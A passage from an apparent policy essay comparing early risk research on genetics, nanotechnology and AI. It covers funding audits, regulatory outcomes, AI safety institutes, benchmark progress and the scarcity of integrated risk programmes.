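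Polanyi's argument applies to funders who try to decide in advance what scientists will discover. Measuring the toxicity of a known product does not require that foresight. Searching for dangers nobody has imagined is closer to the science he described, so a risk programme would be wise to leave some money for researchers to follow their own curiosity.

### Where the four views part

These are the main cruxes, the points on which a change of mind would move someone from one view to another:

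- Supporters of the first view think that imagining a future technology helps people see their present choices, whereas Nordmann thinks it distracts them.
- The first view relies on scientists and citizens to change a technology's direction, while the second relies on officials who control rules and budgets.
- The second view assumes that governments will act on early warnings if the warnings reach the right people in time, which sceptics doubt.
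- The third view needs methods and findings from one technology to be useful for others, and it loses much of its appeal if each technology is a special case.
- Supporters of the first view want to examine a technology's purposes and who controls it, while supporters of the third give priority to the physical and social damage it could do.
- Wildavsky's followers expect most mistakes to be small and correctable, while the third view gives most weight to the few that are not.
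- Polanyi thought that directing science towards public ends would cripple it, while the other views assume that funders can influence its direction without losing the discoveries.

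## Does early risk research change what is built and decided?

The four views differ partly because nobody has settled whether early research affects what is built and decided. Two research programmes have run long enough to provide some evidence. One grew out of the Human Genome Project and has covered the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics since 1990. The other has covered the safety of nanotechnology in the United States and Europe since the early 2000s.

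Early risk research can add to knowledge, change how scientists and firms work, or lead someone with authority to make a different decision. Both programmes produced knowledge and changed some practices, but a decision that would have gone the other way without them is much harder to find.

### The genome programme

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to sequence human DNA that finished in 2003. James Watson, who ran the part of the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in 1988 that some of the money would go to studying the project's social effects. NIH eventually set aside 5% of its genome budget for this, and Congress made that share a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other main American funder, set aside about 3%. Most of the grants went to academics in law, philosophy, medicine and social science, who worked on genetic privacy,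 fair treatment, consent to research and doctors' use of genetic tests.

Some of this work affected how doctors used a genetic test, though not whether anyone developed it. After scientists found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, doctors could test healthy people to see whether they might pass the disease to their children, but nobody knew whether to offer the test to everyone. From 1991 the programme helped pay for trials in clinics, where few people accepted a free test unless they were expecting or planning a baby. In 1997 an expert panel convened by NIH used the results to recommend offering the test mainly to couples expecting or planning a baby and to people with a family history of the disease. American obstetricians and geneticists issued guidelines in 2001.

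Ethical concerns also changed the sequencing work at least once. In 1996 the two agencies recognised that some of the DNA collections in use came from donors who had not properly consented or who might be identifiable. They told the laboratories to move to new collections from anonymous volunteers. The change mattered to the donors but made little difference to what scientists could do with the sequence.

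The American law on genetic discrimination is the best candidate for a decision that early risk research changed. In 1993 a task force of the programme's advisers recommended that health insurers not use genetic information to refuse people cover. Congress restricted the practice for group health plans in 1996, and in 2008 it passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which covers health insurers and most employers. Companies selling life, disability and long-term care insurance can still use genetic information under federal law.

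The advisers supplied arguments and draft principles, and the eventual law resembles what they wanted. But Wisconsin had already passed its own law in 1991, and patients' groups and scientists were lobbying too. The scientists feared that people would refuse to join genetic studies. Because so many people pushed for such a law for so long, nobody can say how much the research added.

Critics complained from early on that the programme had too little connection to policy. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives called for an independent body to review genetic policy, because the programme had no reliable way to turn its findings into decisions. Its academics mostly chose their own topics and published in journals. A working group within the programme tried to advise on policy, but the agencies dissolved it in 1997 after an outside evaluation.

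The other complaint was that the programme stood apart from the science. Its grantees studied the consequences of a project whose goals and timetable others had already set, and the sequencing teams had no duty to respond to their work. This seems fair, but I find it less damning than critics do. The sequence itself was not dangerous, and most of the difficult choices concerned tests, insurance and medical records. Social scientists might also have found the sequencing harder to criticise if they had helped to run it. This separation would be harder to justify in a programme attached to a more hazardous technology.

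The reserved share has continued for more than twenty years after the project ended. The criticism also continued, and Congress asked for social research inside nanotechnology laboratories partly to avoid the same separation. The Arizona centre and the STIR laboratory studies were attempts to do this. Research on whether nanomaterials are safe was larger and mostly separate.

### How much of the nanotechnology money went on risk

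The US government's nanotechnology initiative, which coordinates many agencies, first estimated that about $100 million a year went to risk-related research. After criticism, it published a stricter figure of $38.5 million for fiscal 2006, without listing the projects. Maynard (2006), in *Nanotechnology*, set out to check that figure. He was the chief science advisor of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington policy group, and had previously coordinated nanotechnology safety research for the government.

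His group used public records to sort government projects by how closely they dealt with risk. Projects with any bearing on risk received $30.6 million a year. These included work mainly about new applications, and studies of particles that nobody makes on purpose, such as welding fumes. Projects focused on the risks of engineered nanomaterials received only $10.8 million, about 1% of the nanotechnology budget.

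The government later published a list of 246 projects from 2006, worth $68 million. Maynard (2008) told Congress in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* that only 62 were highly relevant to risk. GAO, the congressional auditor, examined 119 projects from a narrower official total for the same year and found that 22 were not about determining risk. Many of these explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect other hazards. GAO (2012) found a similar problem after four more years of spending.

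| Spending period | Official figure | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | $38.5 million | Maynard: $10.8 million highly relevant |
| 2006, list of 246 projects | $68 million | Maynard: $12.8 million highly relevant |
| 2006, narrower total | $37.7 million | GAO: about 20% not about risk, which leaves about $30 million |
| 2010 | About $90 million | GAO: unclear whether 18% of the projects reviewed were mainly about risk |

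GAO's and Maynard's totals differ mostly because they used different standards. GAO removed projects that were not about risk, while Maynard also removed those in which risk was a side issue. GAO's remaining $30 million is close to Maynard's broader count of $30.6 million.

Maynard's lower figures also need some caution. He relied on published project summaries, and some agencies had not been forthcoming. His group's own larger inventory for 2006 raised the total for highly relevant work from $12.8 million to $20.4 million, because the official list had missed some of it. He also told Congress that European countries had spent about $24 million that year, compared with $13 million in the United States. The larger inventory reduces that gap to about $4 million. Maynard was then arguing for at least $50 million a year of targeted research, so the lower figure helped his case.

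Even the generous counts put risk research at 2% or 3% of the nanotechnology budget in 2006. By 2010 the official share had risen to about 5%, although the auditors doubted the quality of the figures. A draft bill in 2008 would have required 10%, but it never became law.

The choice of projects was arguably a bigger problem than the total. Maynard counted 24 projects in 2005 on how nanomaterials affect the lungs and none specifically on the gut, although companies were already selling nanotechnology products meant to be eaten. Research money also went disproportionately to carbon materials, although silver appeared in nearly as many of the consumer products on his group's list as carbon did. He suspected the emphasis on lungs might simply reflect which toxicologists were most active in the field.

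### What the reviewers found

In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, reviewed the government's plan for safety research. Its *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy* concludes that the plan should not be considered a strategy. Eighteen agencies had agreed on 25 research needs, but they had not set goals, estimated what the work would cost or made anyone responsible for the results. They had also scheduled some of the research oddly, for example postponing for ten years work on new ways to measure the surface area of particles, which they had identified as critical.

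The committee thought the agencies had based their plan on what they could do with their existing staff and money rather than on what people needed to know. It gave them credit for working together, which probably prevented some duplication. But the people coordinating the plan had no power over any agency's budget. They also worked for an initiative whose main purpose was to promote nanotechnology, so the programme fell short on independence, the third test of a credible programme.

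The committee suggested following the example of nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until 1974, when Congress gave regulation to a separate body. Congress did not do the same for nanotechnology.

By the Council's next report, in 2012, the government had appointed a safety research coordinator and published a new strategy. The committee proposed its own research plan and indicators for judging progress, but it still found that nobody had enough authority over money and management to make the agencies follow a common plan.

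The National Research Council's *Research Progress on Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2013) then rated those indicators green, yellow or red. Of 20 research indicators, only one was green, for detecting and describing nanomaterials in simple, well-understood conditions. Researchers were doing worse at tracking the same materials through a body or a river, which matters more for safety. None of the six indicators for how the government organised the work was green, and three were red: central authority over the research, partnerships with industry, and the separation of safety research from promotion.

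The ratings are harsher than they would be for the whole decade, because the committee mainly assessed new activity and momentum since its previous report, published only shortly before. It also found that scientists were producing more and more toxicity data, though many of the studies were poorly suited to predicting risk, partly because researchers often had not worked out which doses were relevant to real exposure.

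### What people learned about hazards

The early findings justified some concern. Carbon nanotubes, which are very thin tubes of carbon, caused inflammation and small areas of scarring in animals' lungs. In one experiment that Maynard describes, rats died within 30 minutes of breathing tiny particles of a material. The same amount of the material in its ordinary form would have counted as a safe daily dose. The scientists had not been looking for risks from nanotechnology, and nobody planned to sell those particles.

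In 2008 scientists injected different carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight ones caused inflammation like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. Injection is very different from how factory workers are exposed, but the result suggested that manufacturers should avoid long, straight nanotubes. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and said the evidence on other types was too weak to classify them.

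Researchers learned that the danger of a small material can depend on its shape, stiffness and coating, and on how much of it people breathe in. In *Settling into the midstream?*, Bosso (2016) reviewed nearly 90 papers from 2003 to 2013 and found a similar change among people who study governance. Early authors often treated nanotechnology as unlike anything before it and worried about repeating the public rejection of genetically modified food. Later authors increasingly drew on existing experience with similar hazards. Bosso argues that if a nanotube resembles an asbestos fibre, people already know enough to keep it out of workers' lungs.

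This was useful to learn, but it weakened the case for a field devoted to nanotechnology. A germ-killing nanomaterial raises the same questions as other pesticides, and one that carries medicine to the brain raises the same questions as other drugs.

### Safer workplaces and missing reports

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) probably did the most to turn this knowledge into practical advice. Its staff measured exposures in factories that made nanomaterials. In 2011 it recommended a limit for very fine titanium dioxide in workplace air that was one eighth of its limit for larger particles. In 2013 it recommended a very low limit for carbon nanotubes and nanofibres, one microgram per cubic metre of air. Employers are not legally required to follow these limits, but before the research they had little idea what to aim for.

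Asking companies to volunteer information worked less well. From 2008 to 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited them to report which nanomaterials they were making and what they knew about the risks, but it received little useful information. Similar schemes in Britain and California also had limited impact, according to Roco, Harthorn and colleagues in *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development*. Their criticism is notable because Mihail Roco was one of the main architects of the American nanotechnology initiative and the account is otherwise optimistic.

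Roco and colleagues also say that regulators were falling behind partly because they were waiting for standard names and measurement methods. A public research programme can supply these, so the programme's slow progress on measurement probably delayed regulation as well as science.

### Which decisions changed

Bosso thinks the old American system for regulating chemicals limited what any research could achieve. The main law, passed in 1976, exempted about 62,000 chemicals already on the market and allowed companies to keep a lot of safety information confidential. The EPA had not tried to use the law to remove a substance from sale since losing a court case over asbestos in 1991. In 2011 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency lacked the information and procedures to manage the risks of nanomaterials effectively. Under that law, even a well-run research programme would have had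 trouble getting a dangerous material off the market.

Congress reformed the law in 2016. Bosso says new nanomaterials were one reason companies and campaigners came to agree that it needed changing. But large chemical firms already had to meet stricter European rules, and public pressure for better regulation had been growing in the states, so nanotechnology was at most one cause among several. The voluntary scheme's failure also led the EPA to start requiring companies in 2017 to report information they already had about certain nanomaterials, though they did not have to do new tests.

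The effect on European rules was more direct. Since 2013, cosmetics makers have had to mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists, and since 2020, companies registering a chemical have had to report specific information on its nanoscale forms. These rules depend on definitions and test methods that safety researchers had been working on. Officials probably could not have written them in the same detail without that work.

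The most visible change to a product was the European Union's 2022 ban on titanium dioxide in food, where it whitens sweets and sauces. The additive contains some nanoscale particles, and in 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer rule out that it damages DNA. British and Canadian authorities considered much the same evidence and left it on sale. Research on nanoscale particles helped bring about the ban, but this isn't a good example of early research, because people had been eating the additive for decades.

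Bosso lists only modest achievements, although he received public funding himself and Guston co-edited the journal's special collection in which the paper appeared. He credits that funding with creating a network of experts outside industry and government, many of whom now teach at universities. He expected them to remember some of the lessons and to speak up about later technologies. He also thought that fundamental change in American regulation would need a crisis of public confidence, which would discourage anyone who hopes research will make a crisis unnecessary.

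By 2016, American funding for social research specifically on nanotechnology had mostly ended. Safety work lasted longer, and federal agencies published an updated research strategy in 2024. The network Bosso describes exists, but it has no budget and no formal duty to warn anyone.

### Europe's attempt at a lasting council

In *Foresight Study on the Risk Governance of New Technologies*, Read, Kass and colleagues described how knowledge of risks could lag behind new products, and how responsibility for nanomaterials was split among many sectors and regulators. The European Commission later invited researchers to design a better, more permanent system of risk governance.

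*Risk Governance of nanotechnology (RIA)*, a European Commission call for proposals, asked for a "transparent, self-sustained and science-based risk governance council". The council was meant to consider scientific evidence alongside the concerns of regulators, industry, insurers and the public. The Commission considered a grant of about €5 million suitable for each project. Applicants also had to show progress on a scale that engineers use to describe how close a new device is to working in practice, although that scale doesn't measure whether people trust an institution.

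Three projects, Gov4Nano, NANORIGO and RiskGONE, began in 2019 and cooperated on the task. By their end in 2023, they had produced guidance, data-sharing methods and online tools. They do not seem to have left behind a self-funding council, and I think requiring one was unrealistic from the start. Companies have little reason to fund a body that might criticise their products, and others would doubt its independence if they did. Governments could have paid, but European agencies were already legally responsible for regulating chemicals, food and medicines. A new council would have needed some of their powers or a steady budget for advising them, and a temporary research grant could provide neither.

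Regulators can use the projects' methods and data without a council, so the money was not necessarily wasted. But the projects are poor evidence that a few years of research funding can create a permanent institution.

### Why a quiet outcome is hard to read

Nanotechnology has not caused an obvious public disaster. Supporters of early risk research could say that the research helped to prevent one, while sceptics could say that there was never much danger. The absence of a disaster is consistent with both explanations, so it is not enough to show which is right.

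Reports of harm might also be rare because nobody is looking for it. Maynard made this point in 2006, when there was no well-documented case of harm from engineered nanomaterials but also no proper surveillance. That year a German company recalled a spray called Magic Nano after users had trouble breathing and some went to hospital. The spray turned out to contain no nanoparticles. In 2009 doctors in Beijing reported finding nanoparticles in the lungs of seven seriously ill factory workers, two of whom died. But the workers had been using a mixture of chemicals in a badly ventilated room, so other scientists doubted that the particles had caused the illnesses. Without records of who breathed in what, it is hard to tell real harm from a false alarm.

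A short record with no illness can prove little about safety. If researchers follow 1,000 exposed workers and none becomes ill, the risk to each worker over that period is probably below about 3 in 1,000, because at that level there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases. To lower that limit to 3 in 10,000, researchers would need to follow 10,000 workers with no cases. The calculation also covers only illnesses that have had time to appear. The cancer most closely linked to asbestos usually develops decades after exposure, and few people had worked with carbon nanotubes before 2000.

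Better evidence could separate the possible explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The risk was small | Exposed people stay healthy over several decades even in workplaces with poor controls, and animals tolerate realistic doses |
| Research helped people to manage a real risk | Exposure fell after the findings appeared, mostly in firms that followed the advice, and people who used the same material without controls became ill more often |
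| Harm is going unnoticed | Long-term records show extra illness among exposed workers, or surveys find damage in places nobody had checked |
| People were hardly exposed, for commercial reasons | Sales and production stayed low before anyone raised safety concerns |

Since 2013, France has required companies to declare the nanomaterials they make, import or distribute, and a public health programme there has enrolled workers who may be exposed to them. Researchers can use such a register to identify the exposed group before anyone falls ill. In the United States, comparing careful and careless firms would now depend mostly on old workplace measurements, if the firms kept them.

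Early risk research might have had much of its effect through decisions inside companies. A firm that tests a stiff nanotube, gets a worrying result and switches to a tangled one has prevented harm without any regulator knowing. But firms might instead have chosen the tangled version because it was cheaper. Only company records from the time, or interviews with the people who made the choice, could show the reason.

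Researchers could more easily study how risk assessments affect government decisions if they planned for it. They could ask officials to write down what they intend to do about a technology before and after reading a new assessment, then compare the two records and check what else changed in between. Neither programme did this systematically, which is one reason people still argue about what the programmes achieved.

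## One technology at a time or all together: the test of AI

The genome and nanotechnology programmes each covered one technology, and neither had a regular way to examine products before their release. The single-technology approach has a much better chance of succeeding with AI. Governments employ specialists who test new AI models, sometimes before public release, and ministers want to know the results. If programmes this strong still overlook serious dangers, weaker ones for other technologies probably do too. If the AI programmes don't overlook them, the case for studying risks together is weaker than supporters of the third view think.

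### Who does the research and who summarises it

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded of the bodies that test AI models. It has about £66 million a year, while its American counterpart gets $10 million, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million. The institute's annual budget is large for research on one technology's risks. In 2010 the whole US government counted about $90 million of nanotechnology safety research, and its auditors doubted the figure.

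The institute runs its own tests and also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which supports work on getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund is £27 million, for about 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI, which makes the kind of model the institute tests, is providing £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

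The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has begun work on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Similar bodies in several countries have formed a network and tested models together, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

Two other well-known efforts summarise research instead of doing it. The first began at a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews published evidence on the most capable AI systems, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel has members nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its scope was narrowed in 2026 to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright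 and environmental effects, which were in the 2025 edition.

The second is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and do not answer to any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. According to its *Preliminary Report*, they cover seven areas, including health, the economy, human rights and the environment, and the next report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

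These bodies cover more ground when they summarize existing research than when they do new research, which costs more. The UN panel covers most of what AI might do to a society, but it can only report what others have found. The institutes can produce new findings, but they mostly study AI models. If nobody has studied how an AI failure would spread through a hospital system, the panel can only point out the gap. OTA, the assessment office that Congress closed in 1995, had the same limitation.

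### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules and then have trouble removing them, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to AI's risks.

This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, and closer still to the UN panel's version, in which governments need evidence that may become clear only after the chance to use it has gone. Waiting has a further disadvantage with AI. Collingridge expected that a society that waited would at least end up well informed. The CFCs that governments restricted in 1987 were the same gases that Molina and Rowland had studied in 1974, but a careful study of an AI model may come out when most of its users have already moved to another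 one. A government that waits may therefore get excellent evidence about a model that is already obsolete.

Testing models before release shortens the delay, but Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that the results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

Another partial remedy is to decide on the response in advance. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models became more capable. Some commitments of this kind take an "if-then" form, in which the company promises to add certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Fuerth's proposal to set performance measures before a policy starts follows similar logic. Deciding in advance avoids a dispute later, but somebody still has to guess which abilities to watch for.

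Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel, said it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement makes the findings hard for the 193 governments that receive them to dismiss, but it also means the newest evidence will usually be missing.

### Eight months of one test

The ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows how quickly evidence can go out of date. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. People with no training can solve every game.

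| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of four tested | 0.37% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Decoder reported the March scores in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* and the July scores in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI produced the 38.3% figure itself. The September results are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the 100% figure in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's 70.3% figure in November.

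In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long conversations. The standard setup is better for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapted one probably matters more for assessing risk because it is closer to what a customer can get from the model.

The scoring exaggerates the starting gap a little, because a model that completes a level in ten times as many actions as the human reference player gets 1% for that level, not 10%. The formula alone does not explain the later scores, though. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

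ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life, and does not treat a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence. The test doesn't measure danger either, but it does show how fast AI systems can gain an ability they lacked. If a project with a three-year grant from March 2026 had assumed that AI systems could not cope with unfamiliar tasks, that assumption would have failed before the project's first annual report.

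The summaries also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, so their February report could not cover ARC-AGI-3, which appeared after that cutoff. They wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November, the World Internet Conference was publishing a chart of task lengths that warned that estimates beyond 16 hours were very uncertain. The chart uses a looser standard, success half the time, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for the difference in standards to explain all of it.

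An interim update to the safety report had already argued in October 2025 that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

A finding about what one model can do may last a few months, but a finding about how long hospitals take to repair their software, or which laboratory skills a person needs to grow a virus, could still be useful after several generations of models. Fast progress is therefore a reason to have permanent testing teams for models, but it does not rule out three-year studies of the places where people use them.

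### How prepared governments are

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report includes the broadest recent comparison of what countries have in place. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the report, with contributors from companies including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. The comparison covers 24 countries: 13 with high incomes, eight with upper-middle incomes and three with lower incomes.

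The team drew up 22 indicators in six groups and broke them down into 130 yes-or-no questions. It answered these from public documents up to 31 August 2026, mainly laws, official announcements and membership lists. It then placed each country in a tier for each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. It describes a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

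| Group of indicators | Ratings in the top two tiers | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources and rules for the government's own use of AI (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Spotting signs of risk (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
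| Cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Joining international bodies (14) | Sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure of information (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability, data and supply chains | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

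These percentages are shares of ratings. The first group has four indicators, so the 24 countries received 96 ratings, of which 49 (51%) were S or A. This does not mean that half the countries are ready for AI, or that the average country is half ready.

The ratings also record whether something exists, not how well it works. For safety research, a country reaches tier A if it has a national research body or programme, a public report since 2024, and either dedicated funding or an official method for assessing risk. The ratings don't account for the amount of funding, the quality of the report or whether any official used it. Only eleven countries passed even this easy test, which fits the UN panel's finding that most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

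A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so countries that publish little may look worse than they are. The researchers chose the 24 countries partly because information was available, and they warn against extending the results to other countries.

The assessment is an example of studying one technology at a time. It counts only rules that explicitly mention AI and excludes general cybersecurity and data-protection laws. A country that required hospitals to report every serious computer failure, whatever the cause, would get no credit for it under incident reporting. Yet such a law might be more useful than one limited to AI, because a hospital that has just lost its records may not know at first whether AI was involved.

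### What specialists can do

The most obvious advantage of a specialised body is access to unreleased models. A company can let a few trusted testers use one, but it is unlikely to do this for every academic interested in risk. In 2026 OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, at the US government's request, to allow time to assess what it could do. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) add in *AISN #77* that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of concerns about hacking.

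These requests gave the assessment a clear client with a decision to make, which nanotechnology researchers seldom had. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, so the episode shows that a government can get time for an assessment, but it doesn't show that the assessment changed anything.

Technical depth matters too, as in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The model scored 7.8% on the official setup because the setup discarded its reasoning after each action. With two settings that any customer could turn on, it scored 38.3%. A specialist might well have asked what the official setup left out, while a generalist who read only the official score would have greatly underestimated what the model could do on this test.

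A programme that covered many technologies would probably miss dangers such as a sudden jump in a new model's abilities or an ability that a test fails to reveal. RAND's study of six catastrophic hazards had two authors for AI, and they stopped searching the literature in September 2023. That was reasonable for a survey, but it would not help anyone judge a model due out next month. The British institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, so its staff can compare each new model with many earlier ones.

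AI specialists also have a running record of reported harm, which nanotechnology lacked. The OECD's incident monitor had about 2,700 records for 2024 and 4,600 for 2025. It collects them from the media, so part of the increase may just reflect more coverage of AI. Even so, a researcher who suspects a new kind of harm can search the monitor for reported cases.

Specialising in one technology makes an institute less independent. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget that promised the AI Security Institute £120 million also gave £140 million to a unit that backs British AI companies. Together with the companies' gifts and the institute's need for their cooperation, this makes the institute look less independent than the third test of a credible programme requires. A broader institute would depend less on any one industry but would also have less access to each.

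### What specialists miss

Institutes that study AI pay attention to biology and hacking, but mainly to find out what a model adds to the danger. The size of the danger often depends on other factors.

In 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Tests can show what a model knows about a pathogen and how well it explains laboratory work, but they cannot easily show whether a beginner could obtain the materials and make the procedure work. Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to tell how much such material barriers hold people back. Biologists might settle that by watching beginners attempt harmless versions of the same procedures, but more tests of the model would not.

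Computer security already provides an example. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. After two days of press coverage, nobody had reported a successful attack, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* describes the shutdowns as a precaution.

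Testing models could have revealed beforehand that AI was getting better at finding software flaws. Predicting the disruption also required knowing how many public services relied on the same old software and how fast their owners could repair it. People who study infrastructure know more about that than people who study AI. The immediate disruption came from the defenders' response, a source of risk that Cremer and Kemp think assessors should count.

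Other dangers come from many systems at once. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found in 2025 that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and trained models. If many banks use the same supplier, a failure there could disrupt them all at once, even if each bank had tested its own system properly and every model worked as intended. An institute that examines models one by one has no reason to look for this shared risk.

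Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues more generally that harm often comes from the way models, companies, users and regulations affect one another, so a model that seems low-risk alone can become dangerous as part of a longer chain of decisions. Companies may also redesign products to fall just outside a high-risk category, which moves the harm to where fewer people are watching. Paz recommends mapping these connections and simulating a rule before adopting it.

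The argument is plausible, but Paz offers no data or worked case, and a simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions about how companies behave. The argument also doesn't require a programme covering several technologies. An AI institute could hire economists to study banks' shared suppliers and social scientists to study the effects of regulation. Only the biological and PHP examples clearly need experts on another hazard.

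Even a very broad AI institute could not say whether its next £10 million would do more good spent on its own work or on monitoring for new viruses. It also would not look for links between risks that don't involve AI, such as how a nuclear war and a scheme to cool the planet might affect each other.

Britain has started to combine two of the fields. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million, and another £65 million will go to biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government has not yet published the lab's detailed remit, so it is too early to say whether biologists will help choose the research questions or mostly use AI tools to answer existing ones. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade body techUK, lists separate funding for biology, model testing and cyber defence,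 but none for studying how the three interact.

A joint laboratory for each pair of fields would soon become impractical. AI, biology, cybersecurity and infrastructure already make six pairs, and ten fields would make 45. Most pairs probably do not warrant a laboratory, but a specialist in one field is badly placed to judge which ones do. Identifying them is a fairly small job for an integrated programme, which could leave the testing of models to the institutes that already do it well.

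## Why few integrated programmes exist

Hardly any existing organisation could do that job and pass the five tests of a credible programme. The AI institutes and the nanotechnology safety programmes fail the first test because each is designed to cover a single technology. Government foresight units look at many technologies, but they mostly review others' research.

Four candidates come closer. Two are disaster research programmes: Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR), which international science bodies and the UN started in 2010, and France's Risks programme (IRiMa), which began in 2023. The other two are the group of institutes that study global catastrophic risk and RAND's 2024 study for the US government.

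| Test | IRDR | IRiMa | Catastrophic risk institutes | RAND study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several technologies or hazards | Yes: floods, earthquakes and many others | Yes: natural, industrial and environmental hazards | Yes: from AI to volcanoes | Yes: six hazards |
| Natural and social science | Partly: the two rarely worked together | Yes: both help to lead it | Yes: from climate models to psychology | Yes: it assessed physical and social harm |
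| Independence | Yes: it had no technology to promote | Partly: public bodies run it with money from an innovation plan | Partly: they rely on a few donors | Yes: emergency planners paid for it |
| Lasting funding | Partly: ten years for an office, little for research | Yes: eight years | Partly: donors can leave, and one leading institute has closed | No: it was a single study |
| Route to decisions | Partly: a UN sponsor, but weak national links | Partly: officials take part, with no known effect yet | Partly: they advise governments but have no regular client | Yes: Congress asked for it |

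IRiMa comes closest, but no candidate fully passes every test. The scores are judgements, and the list could be missing a programme that has attracted little attention abroad. Still, the number of credible candidates listed here ranges from none, if every "partly" counts as a failure, to three, if every "partly" counts as a pass, so "few" seems right.

The gap is wider for emerging technologies. IRDR excluded technological hazards unless a natural disaster caused them, and IRiMa deals mainly with industrial accidents. Only the institutes and RAND's study compare AI and engineered viruses with other dangers, and neither has secure public funding.

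### The size of the field

The research literature on global catastrophes is small too. For *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched an open database of academic work in July 2024 for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". They found 3,437 documents and kept 1,105 after removing irrelevant groups and papers with little connection to the rest. Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

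The yearly figures include some papers that mention the subject only in passing, but the search missed relevant work that uses neither phrase. Papers on nuclear war did not form a separate group, although scientists have studied it for decades. The count is therefore a better guide to how many people use these labels than to how much anyone knows about the dangers.

Mountain hazards clearly get several times as many papers a year as global catastrophes do under either label, even though the counts for the two fields used different databases and methods. Eckert (2025), in *Projet ciblé IRIMONT*, counts about 1,500 French articles on avalanches, landslides and similar risks from 2003 to 2022, or 5.3% of the world total. That implies about 28,000 articles worldwide, or 1,400 a year.

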